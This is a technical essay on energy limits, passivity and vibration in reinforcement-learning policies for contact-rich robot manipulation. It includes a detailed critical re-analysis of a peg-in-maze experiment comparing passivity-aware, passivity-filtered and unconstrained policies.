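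A budget also does not limit how quickly a controller delivers energy. A controller can deliver 6 joules to a 3 kg tool in one burst, bringing it to 2 metres per second, without exceeding the budget. *A Passivity-Based Variable Impedance Controller for Incremental Learning of Periodic Interactive Tasks* (2024) notes that a high enough stiffness can drain a tank instantly, leaving the robot unable to perform its task. Zhang and colleagues prevent this with an energy flow limit, adopted from Shahriari and colleagues, that caps the power leaving the tank. With a 5-watt cap, delivering 6 joules would take at least 1.2 seconds.

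Under the usual definition, a correctly enforced energy budget is enough for passivity, because passivity bounds only the total energy a robot can give out. Zhang and colleagues describe the flow limit as necessary for passivity, but it is an additional restriction on power. A policy that exceeds it has broken a stated limit, but this alone does not show that the robot was active, let alone unstable.

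### What the reward leaves out

The maze reward has no term for energy. Suppose two policies slide the tool along the same 50 cm of wall at the same speed and reach the exit at the same step. Both keep the set point 3 cm inside the wall, but the first uses a stiffness of 300 and presses with 9 newtons, while the second uses 1,000 and presses with 30. If the coefficient of friction is 0.3, the first loses 1.35 joules to friction and the second loses 4.5. Neither force reaches 40 newtons, so the two returns are identical and training does not favor the policy that uses less energy.

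Training favours using more energy where that saves time. With a discount of 0.9, the exit bonus of 1,000 adds 349 to the return if the tool arrives at step 10 and 314 if it arrives at step 11. Arriving one step earlier is worth about 35, not counting the reward for being closer to the exit in the meantime. If a sudden increase in stiffness frees the tool one step sooner, the policy gains that 35 regardless of how many joules the increase adds.

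A penalty for hard collisions does not remove this incentive. Suppose the faster option might cause a collision at step 10, which brings a penalty of 250 and ends the trial without the bonus. Counting only the bonus and the penalty, the faster option still has the higher expected return if the chance of a collision is below 8%. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues add a second network that estimates the risk of breaking a constraint, and a recovery policy that takes over when the risk is high. In the passivity-agnostic version, however, the only constraint is on force, so this safeguard does not respond to energy either.

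Energy affects the return when it has consequences that the reward counts. If a vibration throws the tool against a wall hard enough to end the trial, the policy loses its bonus, and training will tend to remove the vibration. If the vibration stays below the force limit, or grows too slowly to matter before the tool reaches the exit, the policy keeps its bonus and training does not tend to remove it. The reward also does not push every policy towards high energy use. A policy may turn out gentle because soft contact happens to suit the task, but the return guarantees neither low nor high energy use.

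The learning algorithm may also add variation in stiffness. Zhang and colleagues used soft actor-critic, which gives a bonus for varied actions during training. Where stiffness does not affect the reward, this bonus favours stiffness commands that vary from one step to the next. Experimenters often switch off the randomness when they test the policy. This removes the random changes in stiffness, but not those the policy has learned to make in response to its sensors.

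Subtracting an energy penalty from the reward can discourage the policy from adding energy, but it doesn't limit the total, because a large enough bonus can outweigh the penalty for any amount. The designer also has to choose the penalty per joule. Suppose a sudden stiffening at step 10 adds 0.14 joules and brings the tool to the exit at that step instead of the next. The penalty then has to exceed about 714 per joule before the policy does better by waiting. If the penalty is much higher than that, the policy may learn not to push the balls at all.

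The policy may also lack the information it needs to control its energy use. The maze policy's inputs include neither the tool's velocity nor the tank's energy level, so it cannot determine from a single reading how fast energy is leaving the controller or how much remains.

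## Experiments on vibration in learned policies

A policy that issues 20 commands a second can reverse the set point's direction with each one, which shakes the tool back and forth ten times a second. Task rewards rarely discourage this, and several features of reinforcement learning encourage it.

### How a policy comes to reverse its commands

One cause of vibration is a steep response to the sensors. A policy's slope is the change in its command per unit change in its input, and researchers call the largest slope the Lipschitz constant. Suppose a policy like the one in the maze moves its set point from 3 cm behind the tool to 3 cm ahead of it as the force reading falls by 2 newtons. The slope in that range is 3 cm per newton, so sensor noise of 0.1 newtons moves the set point by 3 mm. At a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, this changes the controller's force by 3 newtons, thirty times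 the noise.

Training can favour policies whose commands change sharply with small changes in measurements. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024), switching abruptly between commands was optimal for a pendulum as long as nothing disturbed the measurements, but a small measurement error could then change the command drastically. When the researchers chose the errors to do the most harm, an unrestricted network could not keep the pendulum upright, while a network with a limited slope kept it upright with minor oscillations. Slopes vary widely between tasks. For policies trained on demonstrations, *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) estimated Lipschitz constants (maximum slopes) of about 11 to 15 on a kitchen benchmark, but below 2 for pushing an object and hanging up a tool.

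Rapid reversals can also be the best way to earn reward. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain why with a standard result from optimal control. Suppose a command a, between −1 and 1, changes the state s at the rate f(s) + g(s)a, while the robot earns reward r(s) and pays a cost c(a). At each moment, the best command maximises

r(s) − c(a) + p(f(s) + g(s)a)

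where p is the value of a small change in the state, counting all later reward. If commands cost nothing, this expression is a straight line in a, so the best command lies at one end of the range. It is 1 when pg is positive and −1 when pg is negative. Engineers call this bang-bang control. If pg is 0.4, for example, the best command is 1 without a cost, 0 with a cost of |a|, and 0.2 with a cost of a². Near a target, pg can change sign often, and the command then jumps from one limit to the other. The maze reward charges nothing for a large displacement or a high stiffness unless the push breaks the force limit, so the argument applies there in part.

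During training, the algorithm usually adds a new random number to the command at every update to try out new behaviour, which makes the commands jitter. If these numbers have a standard deviation of 5 mm, successive set points typically differ by about 7 mm even when the network's output is constant. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, that difference changes the force by about 7 newtons.

### What contact adds

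In contact, a policy's command affects its next force reading, which creates a feedback loop that is absent in free air. Suppose the tool rests against a rigid wall and the policy places the set point a distance d(F) ahead of the tool, where F is the last force reading. The next force is Kd(F), where K is the controller's stiffness. If the policy moves the set point back by s metres for each extra newton, a small deviation δ from the steady force becomes −Ksδ at the next update. The deviation shrinks only if Ks is less than 1, so at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, s must stay below 1 mm per newton.

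With a slope of 1.2 mm per newton and a steady push of 10 newtons, a deviation of 0.1 newtons changes sign at each update and grows by 20%. After 26 updates, or 1.3 seconds at 20 updates a second, it exceeds 10 newtons and the tool leaves the wall. The force reading then drops to zero, the policy drives the tool forward again, and the next impact produces a force spike that makes the tool retreat. Contact readings fluctuate even without this instability. *InsertAnything* (2026) reports rapid fluctuations for a robot trained to insert parts using fingertip force, both at first contact and while the robot slides the part to find the hole.

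Contact also changes which vibrations the robot amplifies. A 2 kg tool on a virtual spring of 1,000 newtons per metre resonates at 3.6 cycles per second in free air. When the tool presses on a surface with a stiffness of 7,000 newtons per metre, the resonance rises to 10 cycles per second. A policy that updates 20 times a second can excite this resonance by reversing its command at every update. With damping of 45 N s/m, a force alternating at that frequency with an amplitude of 3 newtons moves the tool 0.4 mm to either side in free air and 1.1 mm on the surface. The contact force then varies by about 7 newtons in each direction, so a tool that presses with less force than that will bounce. A flexible joint adds another spring between the motor and the tool, which creates another resonance that rapid commands can excite.

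The vibration at resonance stops growing after a few cycles and dies away when the alternating force stops, so the robot is stable even while it shakes. The vibration against the rigid wall sustains itself, so that robot is unstable. The two may look the same in a short recording, but reducing the sensor noise shows which is which. Vibration driven by noise shrinks in proportion to the noise, while unstable vibration still grows but takes longer to become large.

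### Measuring smoothness

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a measure that many later studies use. It splits a sequence of commands into vibrations of different frequencies and gives the fast ones more weight:

Sm = (2/(n f_s)) × (M₁f₁ + M₂f₂ + … + M_n f_n)

M_i is the amplitude of the vibration at frequency f_i, n is the number of frequencies, and f_s is the number of commands per second. A lower score means smoother commands.

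Suppose two policies each issue eight commands at 20 per second, and each command adds a step to the last set point. The tool starts in contact with a rigid wall, and the controller has a stiffness of 1,000 N/m. The first policy always steps 1 mm forward, while the second alternates between 3 mm forward and 1 mm back. Both end with the set point 8 mm inside the wall and a force of 8 newtons. The force rises by 1 newton per command under the first policy, but under the second it is 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 9 and then 8 newtons.

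Eight commands give four frequencies: 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 cycles per second. The first policy has no vibration at any of them, so its Sm is 0. The second has an average step of 1 mm and an alternation of 2 mm around it at 10 cycles per second, so

Sm = (2/(4 × 20)) × (2 × 10) = 0.5 mm

A swing of the same 2 mm that took all eight updates to complete would have a frequency of 2.5 and score 0.125.

*Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Raffin, Kober and Stulp, 2020) uses a simpler continuity cost. It divides the change between consecutive commands by the full command range, squares the result, averages the squares and multiplies by 100. If the commanded steps can range from −3 to 3 mm, the alternating policy scores 44, the slow swing about 4 and the constant policy 0.

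Both scores measure commands, so they do not show how far the tool moved or how hard it pressed. Mysore and colleagues' measure also depends on the units of the command, and they warn that comparing scores between different problems may not be meaningful.

### The early experiments

Raffin and colleagues tried ordinary exploration noise on a real robot neck driven by four tendons. The policy could change the tendon forces by up to 5 newtons, 30 times a second. They stopped the run early because the noise was damaging the tendons, which would have broken from friction on their bearings if the run had continued. This is evidence that exploration noise can damage a robot during training, but it does not show that the robot was unstable or that a finished policy would have caused the same damage.

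Their alternative makes the noise a function of the robot's state and redraws that function only every few updates. Between redraws, similar states receive similar noise. They tested it in four simulated walking tasks with soft actor-critic, the algorithm that trained the maze policy. Redrawing the function every eight updates lowered the continuity cost in all four tasks. The average return was higher in three tasks and about 5% lower in the fourth.

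They then trained two policies on the neck for two hours each, one with the new noise and the other with a filter that suppressed changes faster than 2 cycles per second. Both tracked a test trajectory with an average position error below 3 mm. The filtered policy was more jittery, with an average change between updates of 0.38 degrees, compared with 0.20 for the other policy and 0.16 for a conventional passivity-based controller.

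Mysore and colleagues studied the finished policy instead. Their simplest test was a tracking problem without noise or complicated dynamics, where the ideal command equals the distance to the goal. The trained policies nevertheless came close to using only two commands and oscillated around the goal. To prevent this, the researchers added two penalties to training:

λ_T‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ + λ_S‖π(s_t) − π(s̄)‖

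Here π(s) is the policy's command in state s. The first term penalises changes in the command from one moment to the next. The second penalises the difference between the commands in the actual state and in a slightly altered state s̄, which discourages steep slopes in π. λ_T and λ_S are the weights of the two penalties.

In tests on a real drone, an earlier learned controller, whose reward was designed to encourage smoothness, drew 22.9 amps on average. Ten policies trained with the new penalties averaged 4.9 amps, and their Sm was 96% lower. Their average tracking error was higher, at 9.3 degrees per second against 5.2. The earlier controller was its developers' best, but it was trained with a different reward, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference. A conventional controller tracked better than either, with an error of 5.0 degrees per second, and drew 8.1 amps.

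The same study found that networks that act much faster than the system can respond are more prone to jitter. *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026) reports a related problem in learning from demonstrations, where training at 60 commands a second generally gave worse results than training at 15. Sending commands less often limits how fast a policy can shake the tool, but it also lengthens the sampling period, so a policy that reacts to position needs more physical damping to stay passive.

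Seyde and colleagues tested how far simulated tasks reward extreme commands. They restricted policies to the two ends of the command range and trained them with four algorithms on tasks such as walking, running and balancing a pole. These policies generally performed about as well as policies that could choose any value. The unrestricted policies often learned to use the extremes too, especially when walking or spinning an object with a finger. When balancing a pole, they used extreme commands to swing it up and small ones to hold it there.

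The two-valued policies were about as robust to sensor noise and delay as the others. The researchers suggest that the robot's dynamics smooth out the jumps in the commands, but they warn that such commands can damage real machines. The smoothing may be weaker in contact, where a stiff surface can raise the tool's resonant frequency to that of the command reversals.

### What smoothness penalties cost

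A penalty on large commands can stop a policy from learning the task. When Seyde and colleagues rewarded only success and penalized large commands, the unrestricted policies learned to do almost nothing. With more frequent rewards, penalties on large or changing commands made the motion smoother but lowered the running robot's score on the original task.

Ko, Goo and Hong (2026), in *DAMPER*, examine why such penalties often work poorly. At each training step, the reward and the penalty each contribute a change to the network. If the penalty's change is much smaller, it has little effect, and if the two changes conflict, they partly cancel. Their method removes the part of the penalty's change that opposes the reward's, then scales what remains according to the size of the reward's change.

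The researchers compared this method with five others on six simulated tasks, using two learning algorithms and five training runs for each combination. It reduced vibration in all 12 combinations of task and algorithm and gave the lowest vibration score in eight. With TD3, a common learning algorithm, a hopping robot's vibration score fell from 3.06 to 0.24, but its return also fell, from 3,604 to 3,078. When the researchers kept the conflicting part of the change, vibration fell further, to 0.05, but the return dropped to 317. On a lunar-landing task, the full method improved both vibration and return. Vibration also depended on the learning algorithm. Without any penalty, the hopper scored 0.71 with soft actor-critic, compared with 3.06 with TD3. The study did not include a physical robot.

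*DAMPER* measures smoothness by the frequencies in the commands, as do two other recent simulation studies. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) added sensor noise to its tests and found generally higher frequencies in the commands of a policy trained without a smoothness penalty. *Athena-WBC* (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to follow recorded motions. Without smoothness terms, the study's ratio for energy in rapid vibration was 0.063, compared with 0.009 for a baseline controller. Smoothness penalties in the reward reduced jitter but could limit how well the robot followed the motions. Penalties on the policy itself suppressed the vibration and still allowed the robot to follow the test motion shown in the study.

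Penalties also have practical drawbacks. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) notes that a penalty in the reward works only if the policy happens to produce smooth behaviour during training, and that someone has to tune its weight by hand. Penalising the slope directly takes less tuning but makes training much slower.

### Limits on slope, and filters

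A penalty discourages steep slopes without ruling them out. A designer can instead build a limit into the network. *TACO* (2025), which trained a drone to perform acrobatics, checks after each training update how much each layer of the network can stretch its input, and scales down any layer that exceeds a limit k. The slope of the whole network then satisfies

slope ≤ k^L × ‖K_i‖ × ‖K_o‖

where L is the number of layers, and K_i and K_o rescale the network's input and output. With four layers and k equal to 1.5, the first factor is about 5.1.

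For contact, such a limit could keep Ks below 1 against the rigid wall. At a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per meter, however, this requires a slope below 1 mm per newton, so the force reading has to change by more than 30 newtons to move the set point by 3 cm. The policy then responds as weakly to a real collision as to noise. The bound is also a worst case, so the actual slope may be well below it and the designer may have restricted the network more than necessary.

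A low-pass filter removes rapid changes from the commands or the sensor readings, which can help in contact. In the rigid-wall example, if the policy responds to the average of the latest force reading and the previous average, slopes of up to 3 mm per newton are stable, instead of up to 1. *InsertAnything* smooths its force readings with a running average of this kind before they reach the policy.

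Filtering a policy's commands also delays them. Suppose a policy reacts to position like a spring of stiffness K, and a simple filter with time constant τ smooths its commands. The force then lags behind the motion, and at low frequencies the lag acts like a negative damper of strength Kτ. The robot needs at least Kτ of physical damping to be passive. A filter that starts to cut vibrations at 2 cycles per second has a time constant of about 0.08 seconds, so a robot with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m needs about 80 N s/m of damping to be passive. A 5 kg mass on this filtered spring becomes unstable if the damping is below about 46 N s/m. Without the filter, and with immediate updates, any positive damping would keep it stable.

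Adding a filter can also worsen the performance of a policy trained without one. Mysore and colleagues added three kinds of filter to a trained network on their simple tracking problem. Two caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and the third caused a complete loss of control. Training with the filter avoids this mismatch, but the network then needs a record of recent states, and the researchers could not get this approach to work on the drone. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* adds that filters greatly reduce a robot's ability to respond to disturbances. In contact tasks, these disturbances include unexpected collisions.

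### Evidence from robots in contact

Most of these results come from drones, walking robots and simulated motion without sustained contact. Jitter should have the same causes in contact tasks, because it comes from the network, the learning algorithm and the reward. But contact adds a feedback loop and changes the resonances, so the measured improvements may not carry over.

*LAMP* (2026) comes closer to contact-rich manipulation. It trained a real robot hand on four tasks, including pulling a tissue and opening a drawer, in which a small, sudden finger movement can break contact or tip the object over. The policies learned first from demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. When a policy commanded each finger joint directly, the hand jittered and often lost its grip on the object. After reinforcement learning, the success rate was zero in three tasks and 15% in the fourth. In the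 drawer task, reinforcement learning lowered the success rate from 20% to zero.

Another version took recent motion into account and limited the policy to combinations of finger movements close to those in the demonstrations. It moved smoothly and succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials. This version also had far fewer numbers to choose at each update, so smoothness is not the only possible explanation for its success. Without that reduction, final success fell to between 20% and 85%.

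*NestDex* (2026) isolates the effect of smoothing better, though its policy learned from demonstrations. A robot hand using the same policy grasped a water bottle in nine of ten trials when the policy's overlapping predictions were averaged, and in seven without averaging. These are too few trials to establish a difference in success, but without averaging the hand also kept up a stronger effort after closing, which suggests more abrupt contact.

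The type of command also matters. In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation to pick up and push a block, then ran them on a real arm. Of four types of command, joint velocities gave the smoothest motion and the best task performance, probably because a velocity command changes the position gradually, whereas a position controller immediately multiplies every jump in its target by the stiffness. But this kind of velocity control has no virtual spring to regulate a sustained push.

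A robot can issue perfectly smooth commands without being passive. A policy that keeps the set point 3 cm ahead of the tool at constant stiffness issues the same command at every update, so its Sm and continuity cost are both zero. It still delivers energy as long as the surface gives way. Conversely, a policy that moves its set point rapidly back and forth inside a rigid wall scores badly on both measures but delivers no energy to the wall.

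## A controlled comparison: full task success with energy limits broken

The policy that found the maze exit in every trial comes from a larger experiment. Zhang and colleagues trained some policies with energy limits and others without, then ran them with and without a passivity filter. This filter sits between the policy and the controller and changes any command that would break an energy limit. The maze, the arm and the learning algorithm stayed the same, so differences in energy use should come mainly from those two choices. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Embodied Intelligence* (2026), describes the experiment with some added detail and lists the paper as still under review at a journal.

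### The maze and the training runs

A simulated Franka Panda, a seven-joint arm, moves a peg through the maze. *Bresa* (2025), from the same laboratory, uses this kind of maze and describes a channel with four turns and a peg 30 mm in diameter and 55 mm long. In a channel 50 mm wide, the peg has 20 mm of free play.

The policy chooses two stiffnesses at each step, one along the commanded direction of motion and one across it. The arm can therefore push hard against a ball in front of it while yielding to a wall at its side. The vertical stiffness stays at 750.

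Before training began in the MuJoCo simulator, the researchers recorded 40,000 steps of random movement in several parts of the maze, and 1,363 of those steps broke a constraint. They used this data to pretrain the safety critic, a network that estimates risk, and the recovery policy, which takes over when the estimated risk exceeds 0.65. Both then continued to learn in the maze alongside the main policy.

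The critic discounts future violations by a factor of 0.85 per step. In the usual formulation, a violation that is sure to happen has a risk of 1 if it is immediate, 0.72 if it is two steps away and 0.61 if it is three steps away. The recovery policy would therefore react to such a violation only in the last two steps before it. That may be enough to soften a collision, but an energy budget runs down over a whole trial. The critic's inputs are the forces and torques at the wrist and the proposed command, none of which directly measures how much of the budget is left.

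Zhang and colleagues made policies aware of energy by adding constraints to their training. A policy breaks the budget constraint when the energy tank would fall to its lower limit, and the flow constraint when energy leaves the tank too fast. Either violation ends the episode, as does a contact force above 40 newtons. The researchers tried budgets of 10, 8, 6 and 4 joules without a flow limit, and paired each of the 8 and 4 joule budgets with flow limits of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 watts. They trained each of these ten versions, and a passivity-agnostic version with only the force limit, from ten random seeds.

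They found these ranges in preliminary trials. They raised the force limit to a value another group had used, so that the experiment would focus on energy. They did not base either choice on measurements of what would damage the peg, the maze or the arm.

### Four conditions and the filter

The two choices give four conditions, which the study names as follows.

| Condition | Energy limits in training | Filter when the policy runs |
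|---|---|---|
| Passivity-agnostic | no | no |
| Passivity-filtered | no | yes |
| Passivity-aware | yes | no |
| Passivity-ensured | yes | yes |

The filter acts at each controller update. For one direction of motion, it first calculates the power that the virtual spring delivers to the tool:

P = Ke·v

As before, K is the stiffness, e the distance from the tool to the set point and v the tool's velocity. If P is above the flow limit P_max, the filter calculates a scaling factor

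α = P_max / P

and otherwise it sets α to 1. It then multiplies the controller's entire force by this factor:

F = α(Ke − Dv)

Suppose the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre, the set point is 3 cm ahead of the tool and the tool moves at 5 cm per second. The spring pulls with 30 newtons and delivers 1.5 watts. Under a limit of 0.5 watts, α is one third, so the spring force drops to 10 newtons. The filter also reduces the damping force, which resists the tool's motion, by the same factor, from about 2.2 newtons to 0.7.

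When the tool is at rest, P is zero and α is 1, so the filter leaves the force unchanged, even if the tool is pressing on a rigid wall with more than 40 newtons.

After scaling the flow, the filter subtracts the energy from the tank. If the tank would reach its lower limit, the filter rejects the new stiffness and keeps the previous one. Zhang and colleagues reason that this leaves an ordinary impedance controller with constant stiffness, which is passive.

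That holds only while the set point stays still. The published equations include no step that stops the set point or cuts the spring force when the tank is empty. If the filter then holds the stiffness at 300 newtons per meter while the policy keeps the set point 3 cm ahead of the tool, the spring pulls with 9 newtons and delivers 4.5 joules over the next 50 cm, none of which the tank records. At 5 cm per second, the power is 0.45 watts, too low to trigger the flow limit. The published filter therefore enforces the flow limit, but it needs another rule, such as holding the set point still, to guarantee passivity after the tank runs out.

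### Why the researchers trained without the filter

Zhang and colleagues trained the policy with the filter off, although leaving it on would have let the policy learn to work within it. They reasoned that the filter would become part of the policy's environment, so the same command could produce different results depending on the filter's internal variables. This would make the effect of a command harder to learn. They also object that an earlier study, which trained with an active tank, relied on the policy learning passivity only indirectly. With an explicit constraint, each violation gives the safety critic a labelled example.

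The first objection has some merit. In the example above, the same command at the same position produces a third as much force when the tool is moving at 5 cm per second as when it is standing still. The filter's response also depends on the tank's level, and the policy receives neither that level nor the tool's velocity.

But a budget constraint has the same problem. Identical positions, forces and commands may end a training episode when the tank is nearly empty but not when it is fuller, so the policy can only learn to use less energy on average. A policy trained without the filter also first encounters it after learning has finished. Adding the tank's level and the tool's velocity to the policy's inputs might ease both problems, but the study did not try this.

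### Success under each policy's own limits

During training, success generally fell as the researchers added or tightened limits. The policies with a 10-joule budget were an exception and succeeded more often than the agnostic ones. Flow limits reduced success the most. In all but the loosest combination of budget and flow limit, the policies had at most a few successes per hundred violations.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a flow limit discourages abrupt changes in stiffness and makes the policy too cautious to explore. Episodes ending early probably contributed too. With the stiffness at 1,000 and the set point 3 cm ahead, the tool exceeds 0.3 watts at only 1 cm per second. If most episodes end in the first part of the maze, the policy rarely reaches the exit and has little chance to learn from the bonus.

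None of the policies with a flow limit broke the force limit during training. They may have touched the walls more gently, but the flow constraint could also have ended episodes before a hard collision. A tool that approaches a wall at 5 cm per second with a spring force of 30 newtons has already exceeded every flow limit in the study. Its episode ends before it touches the wall, so any collision that would have followed is not counted.

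The energy records are more direct evidence of learning. In the example the researchers plot, a policy with an energy budget used less energy in episode 100 than in episode 1 and spread it more evenly over the episode. In another plot, the policy drew power from the tank when it stiffened the spring during a movement, and larger increases in stiffness drew more.

The researchers then tested the agnostic policies and three of the energy-limited versions, each under the limits it had trained with. They ran 100 trials for each of three seeds.

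| Energy limits in training and test | Violations in 300 trials | Success rate (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 100% ± 0 |
| 8 J budget | 2 of the force limit | 99.3% ± 0.9 |
| 4 J budget | 26 of the budget | 91.3% ± 3.9 |
| 8 J budget and 0.7 W flow limit | 7 of the budget | 62% ± 40.1 |

Only the energy-limited policies could fail by using too much energy, so these success rates are not directly comparable. With a budget of 4 joules, all 26 failures were budget violations. Each violation ended its trial, so nobody knows how many of those arms would otherwise have reached the exit. The drop from 100% to 91.3% may be due entirely to the stricter rule, with no loss of ability to solve the maze.

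The policies with a flow limit failed in 114 trials, but only seven of those involved a violation. The other 107 probably ran out of time, since Zhang and colleagues mention elsewhere that some runs got stuck in the maze.

The three seeds behind the 62% average also differed widely. With 100 trials per seed, only success counts of 98, 82 and 6 fit the reported mean and standard deviation. (This assumes that the researchers divided by three when they calculated the standard deviation, which is the only way to obtain their figure of 0.9 for the 8-joule policies.) One seed therefore produced a policy nearly as good as the agnostic ones, while another produced one that hardly ever found the exit. If the weakest seed had also scored 98, the average would have been about 93%. Three seeds are too few to estimate how often training with a flow limit fails, but these results suggest that the limit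 made learning unreliable without making the task impossible.

The 4-joule policies succeeded less often during training than those with 8 joules and a flow limit, but they did better in the test. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tighter budget delayed learning but led to a better final policy. That conclusion is tentative because results differed widely between seeds and the test included only three of the ten seeds.

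### The same limits for every policy

In the deployment test, the researchers ran all four kinds of policy with an energy budget of 6 joules and a flow limit of 0.5 watts, with and without the filter, and did not retrain any of them. Without the filter, the agnostic policy, which had reached the exit in all 300 earlier trials, performed worst because it consistently broke the flow limit.

The other policies also faced a stricter flow limit in the test than in training. Those with only a budget had trained with no flow limit, and those with a flow limit had trained at 0.7 watts. The test shows that learning under one set of limits does not ensure compliance with another, and the researchers conclude that training cannot guarantee passivity without the filter.

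A run counts as a flow violation if it exceeds the 0.5-watt limit even once. Most of the agnostic policy's filtered runs lasted about 30 seconds. Zhang gives the policy's rate as 100 commands a second in one part of the thesis and 10 in another, so a 30-second run contains either 3,000 commands or 300. If each command had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the limit, only about 5% of runs with 300 commands would avoid a violation. A policy could therefore break the limit in nearly every run even if 99% of its commands stayed within it. The size and duration of the excesses would measure severity better than the number of failed runs does.

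With the filter on, no policy broke an energy limit, largely because the filter is designed to reduce the power before it can exceed the limit. The design also partly explains the increase in recorded successes. If violations end trials, preventing them lets the same policy continue to the exit.

The arm still solved the maze, which is the more informative result. Zhang and colleagues report full success for the filtered agnostic policy and for the policies trained with 4 and 8 joules, although they count two force violations for the 8-joule policy. The filter reduced the controller's force whenever the spring's power exceeded 0.5 watts, and the agnostic policy had never trained with it. That policy could evidently reach the exit without the extra power.

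Training with a budget also reduced energy use when every policy ran behind the same filter. Over 300 runs per policy, the agnostic policy drained its tank fastest on average, and the 4-joule policy used the least energy. The 4-joule policy took somewhat longer to finish, so slower movement could explain part of its saving. Zhang reports that the 8-joule policy finished slightly faster on average than the agnostic one and still used less energy, so slower movement does not explain its saving.

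This is the study's best evidence for energy-aware training, because the policies faced the same limits and solved the same task. The filter had already reduced the agnostic policy's consumption, so the difference might be larger without the filter. The researchers expect the agnostic policy to be more likely to fail in a longer or more complex maze, which they did not test, because it could exhaust its budget before reaching the exit.

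### What a broken limit shows about instability

According to the paper's introduction, a policy trained without regard to stability might cause rapid vibration or accumulate energy without bound. According to its abstract, standard reinforcement learning does not satisfy stability in contact-rich tasks. The experiments support a narrower claim about energy limits.

A passive controller can violate the flow limit, because the tank also supplies the power that an ordinary passive spring would release. Suppose someone pulls a 5 kg tool 3 cm away from a fixed set point and lets go, with the stiffness constant at 1,000 newtons per metre and the damping set by the maze's rule. As the tool moves back, the spring's power peaks at about 5 watts, ten times the limit in the deployment test. The spring releases only the 0.45 joules that the person put into it, so the controller is passive, and the tool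 settles at the set point.

An active controller can also stay within both limits for a whole trial. The policy in the earlier example stiffens the spring from 300 to 1,000 each time an object has pushed the tool 2 cm from its set point. With one smooth cycle every two seconds, the spring's power peaks at about 0.4 watts. Each cycle takes 0.14 joules from the tank, and the object gains about 0.1 joules after damping. A 6-joule tank would last well over a minute at this rate, so a 30-second run would record no violation.

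Breaking the budget is stronger evidence that a policy is adding energy, because a spring with a fixed set point and constant stiffness could not deliver a net 6 joules in the maze unless something else first supplied them. But a policy has to add some energy to move the peg through the maze. If it keeps the set point 3 cm ahead of the tool at the lowest stiffness, the spring pulls with 9 newtons and delivers about 6.3 joules over the 70 cm channel. That would exceed the budget even with constant stiffness and no vibration, and the energy might just go into friction and pushing the balls.

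The tank also doesn't account for the energy the damper absorbs. Crossing 70 cm at a steady speed in 30 seconds would lose about 0.4 to 0.7 joules to damping, depending on the stiffness. The arm would receive that much less energy than the tank releases, and faster, jerkier motion would widen the difference. The researchers would have to combine the measured contact force with the velocity at the contact to find how much energy entered the walls and balls.

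Zhang and colleagues measured success, violations, energy and running time. They did not report a frequency spectrum of the motion or the forces, and they did not disturb the arm during steady contact to see whether the resulting motion died away. Either check could have revealed a vibration that the success rate and the energy tank missed.

The perfect score is weak evidence against severe instability in this maze. If a vibration against a rigid wall kept growing, it would eventually push the force above 40 newtons or stop the peg from advancing, and neither caused a failure in the agnostic policy's 300 trials. A vibration that grew slowly or stayed at a few newtons could still have occurred.

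### Three trials per policy on the real arm

To check whether the simulated results carried over, the researchers ran the best policy of each kind three times on a real Franka arm, without further training. The three policies trained with energy limits completed all nine trials, while the agnostic policy failed one of its three. According to Zhang, the agnostic policy used energy more aggressively and applied excessive force at the turn.

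One failure in 12 trials is weak evidence about which training method is safer. If the failure had nothing to do with training and was equally likely in every trial, there would still be a one-in-four chance of it occurring in one of the agnostic policy's three trials.

The kind of failure is also unclear. The paper labels the agnostic policy's energy record as filtered and explains that the filter kept the policy passive, but the caption to a photograph of the failure describes the behaviour as non-passive. The paper also reports that the robot completed each experiment without breaking the force or energy limits, which is hard to reconcile with a trial that failed because of excessive force.

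The filter was most likely on in all 12 trials. If so, the failure is not evidence of what an unfiltered policy does, and the hardware comparison is between policies trained with and without energy limits. If the filter was off for the failed trial, the word "non-passive" might be accurate, but the result would not be comparable with the other policies' filtered trials.

The energy records from the real arm are more consistent with the simulation. In both, the agnostic policy drained its tank fastest and the 4-joule policy used the least energy. The absolute rates differed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to real friction and errors in the simulated model. This agreement is encouraging, but three trials of one selected policy of each kind are too few to show how much energy policies trained from other seeds would save on hardware.

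The failure at the turn could have happened even if the filter was working as intended. If the peg was stuck in a corner, a single permitted command could have pressed it there with about 42 newtons, and the filter does not reduce the force on a tool at rest. A force recording from the failed trial, together with the tank's level and the value of α, would show whether this happened.

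## Experiments that measure contact force as well as success

Policies that succeed about equally often can press with very different forces. *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (Brown, Hollinger and Lee, 2026) trains and compares policies that command the arm in different ways, using a peg that breaks when the force on it gets too high. It records average force and broken pegs as well as success.

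### Choosing between position and force

Under impedance control, misjudging the position of the surface changes the contact force. The hybrid policies in this study can avoid this by commanding a force directly. For each of the three directions in which the tool can move, the policy outputs a set point, a desired force f_d and a choice between them. Leaving out corrections for the arm's inertia and weight, position control follows the usual impedance law, and force control follows

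F = k_f(f_d − f)

Here f is the measured contact force and k_f is a fixed gain. The policy can therefore press the peg down with a chosen force while using position control to move it sideways.

Force control is risky in free air because nothing pushes back on the tool. The contact force f stays at zero, and with no damping in the force law, the tool keeps accelerating. A policy that uses force control early in training usually fails and stops choosing it. To counter this, the researchers added a training term that penalises force control in free air and position control in contact.

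Ordinary training also adjusts both the set point and the desired force after each trial, even though the controller used only one of them. The researchers' method, Mode-Aware Training for Contact Handling (MATCH), adjusts only the one the controller used. The hybrid policies learned about as quickly as position-only policies with this change, and took considerably longer without it.

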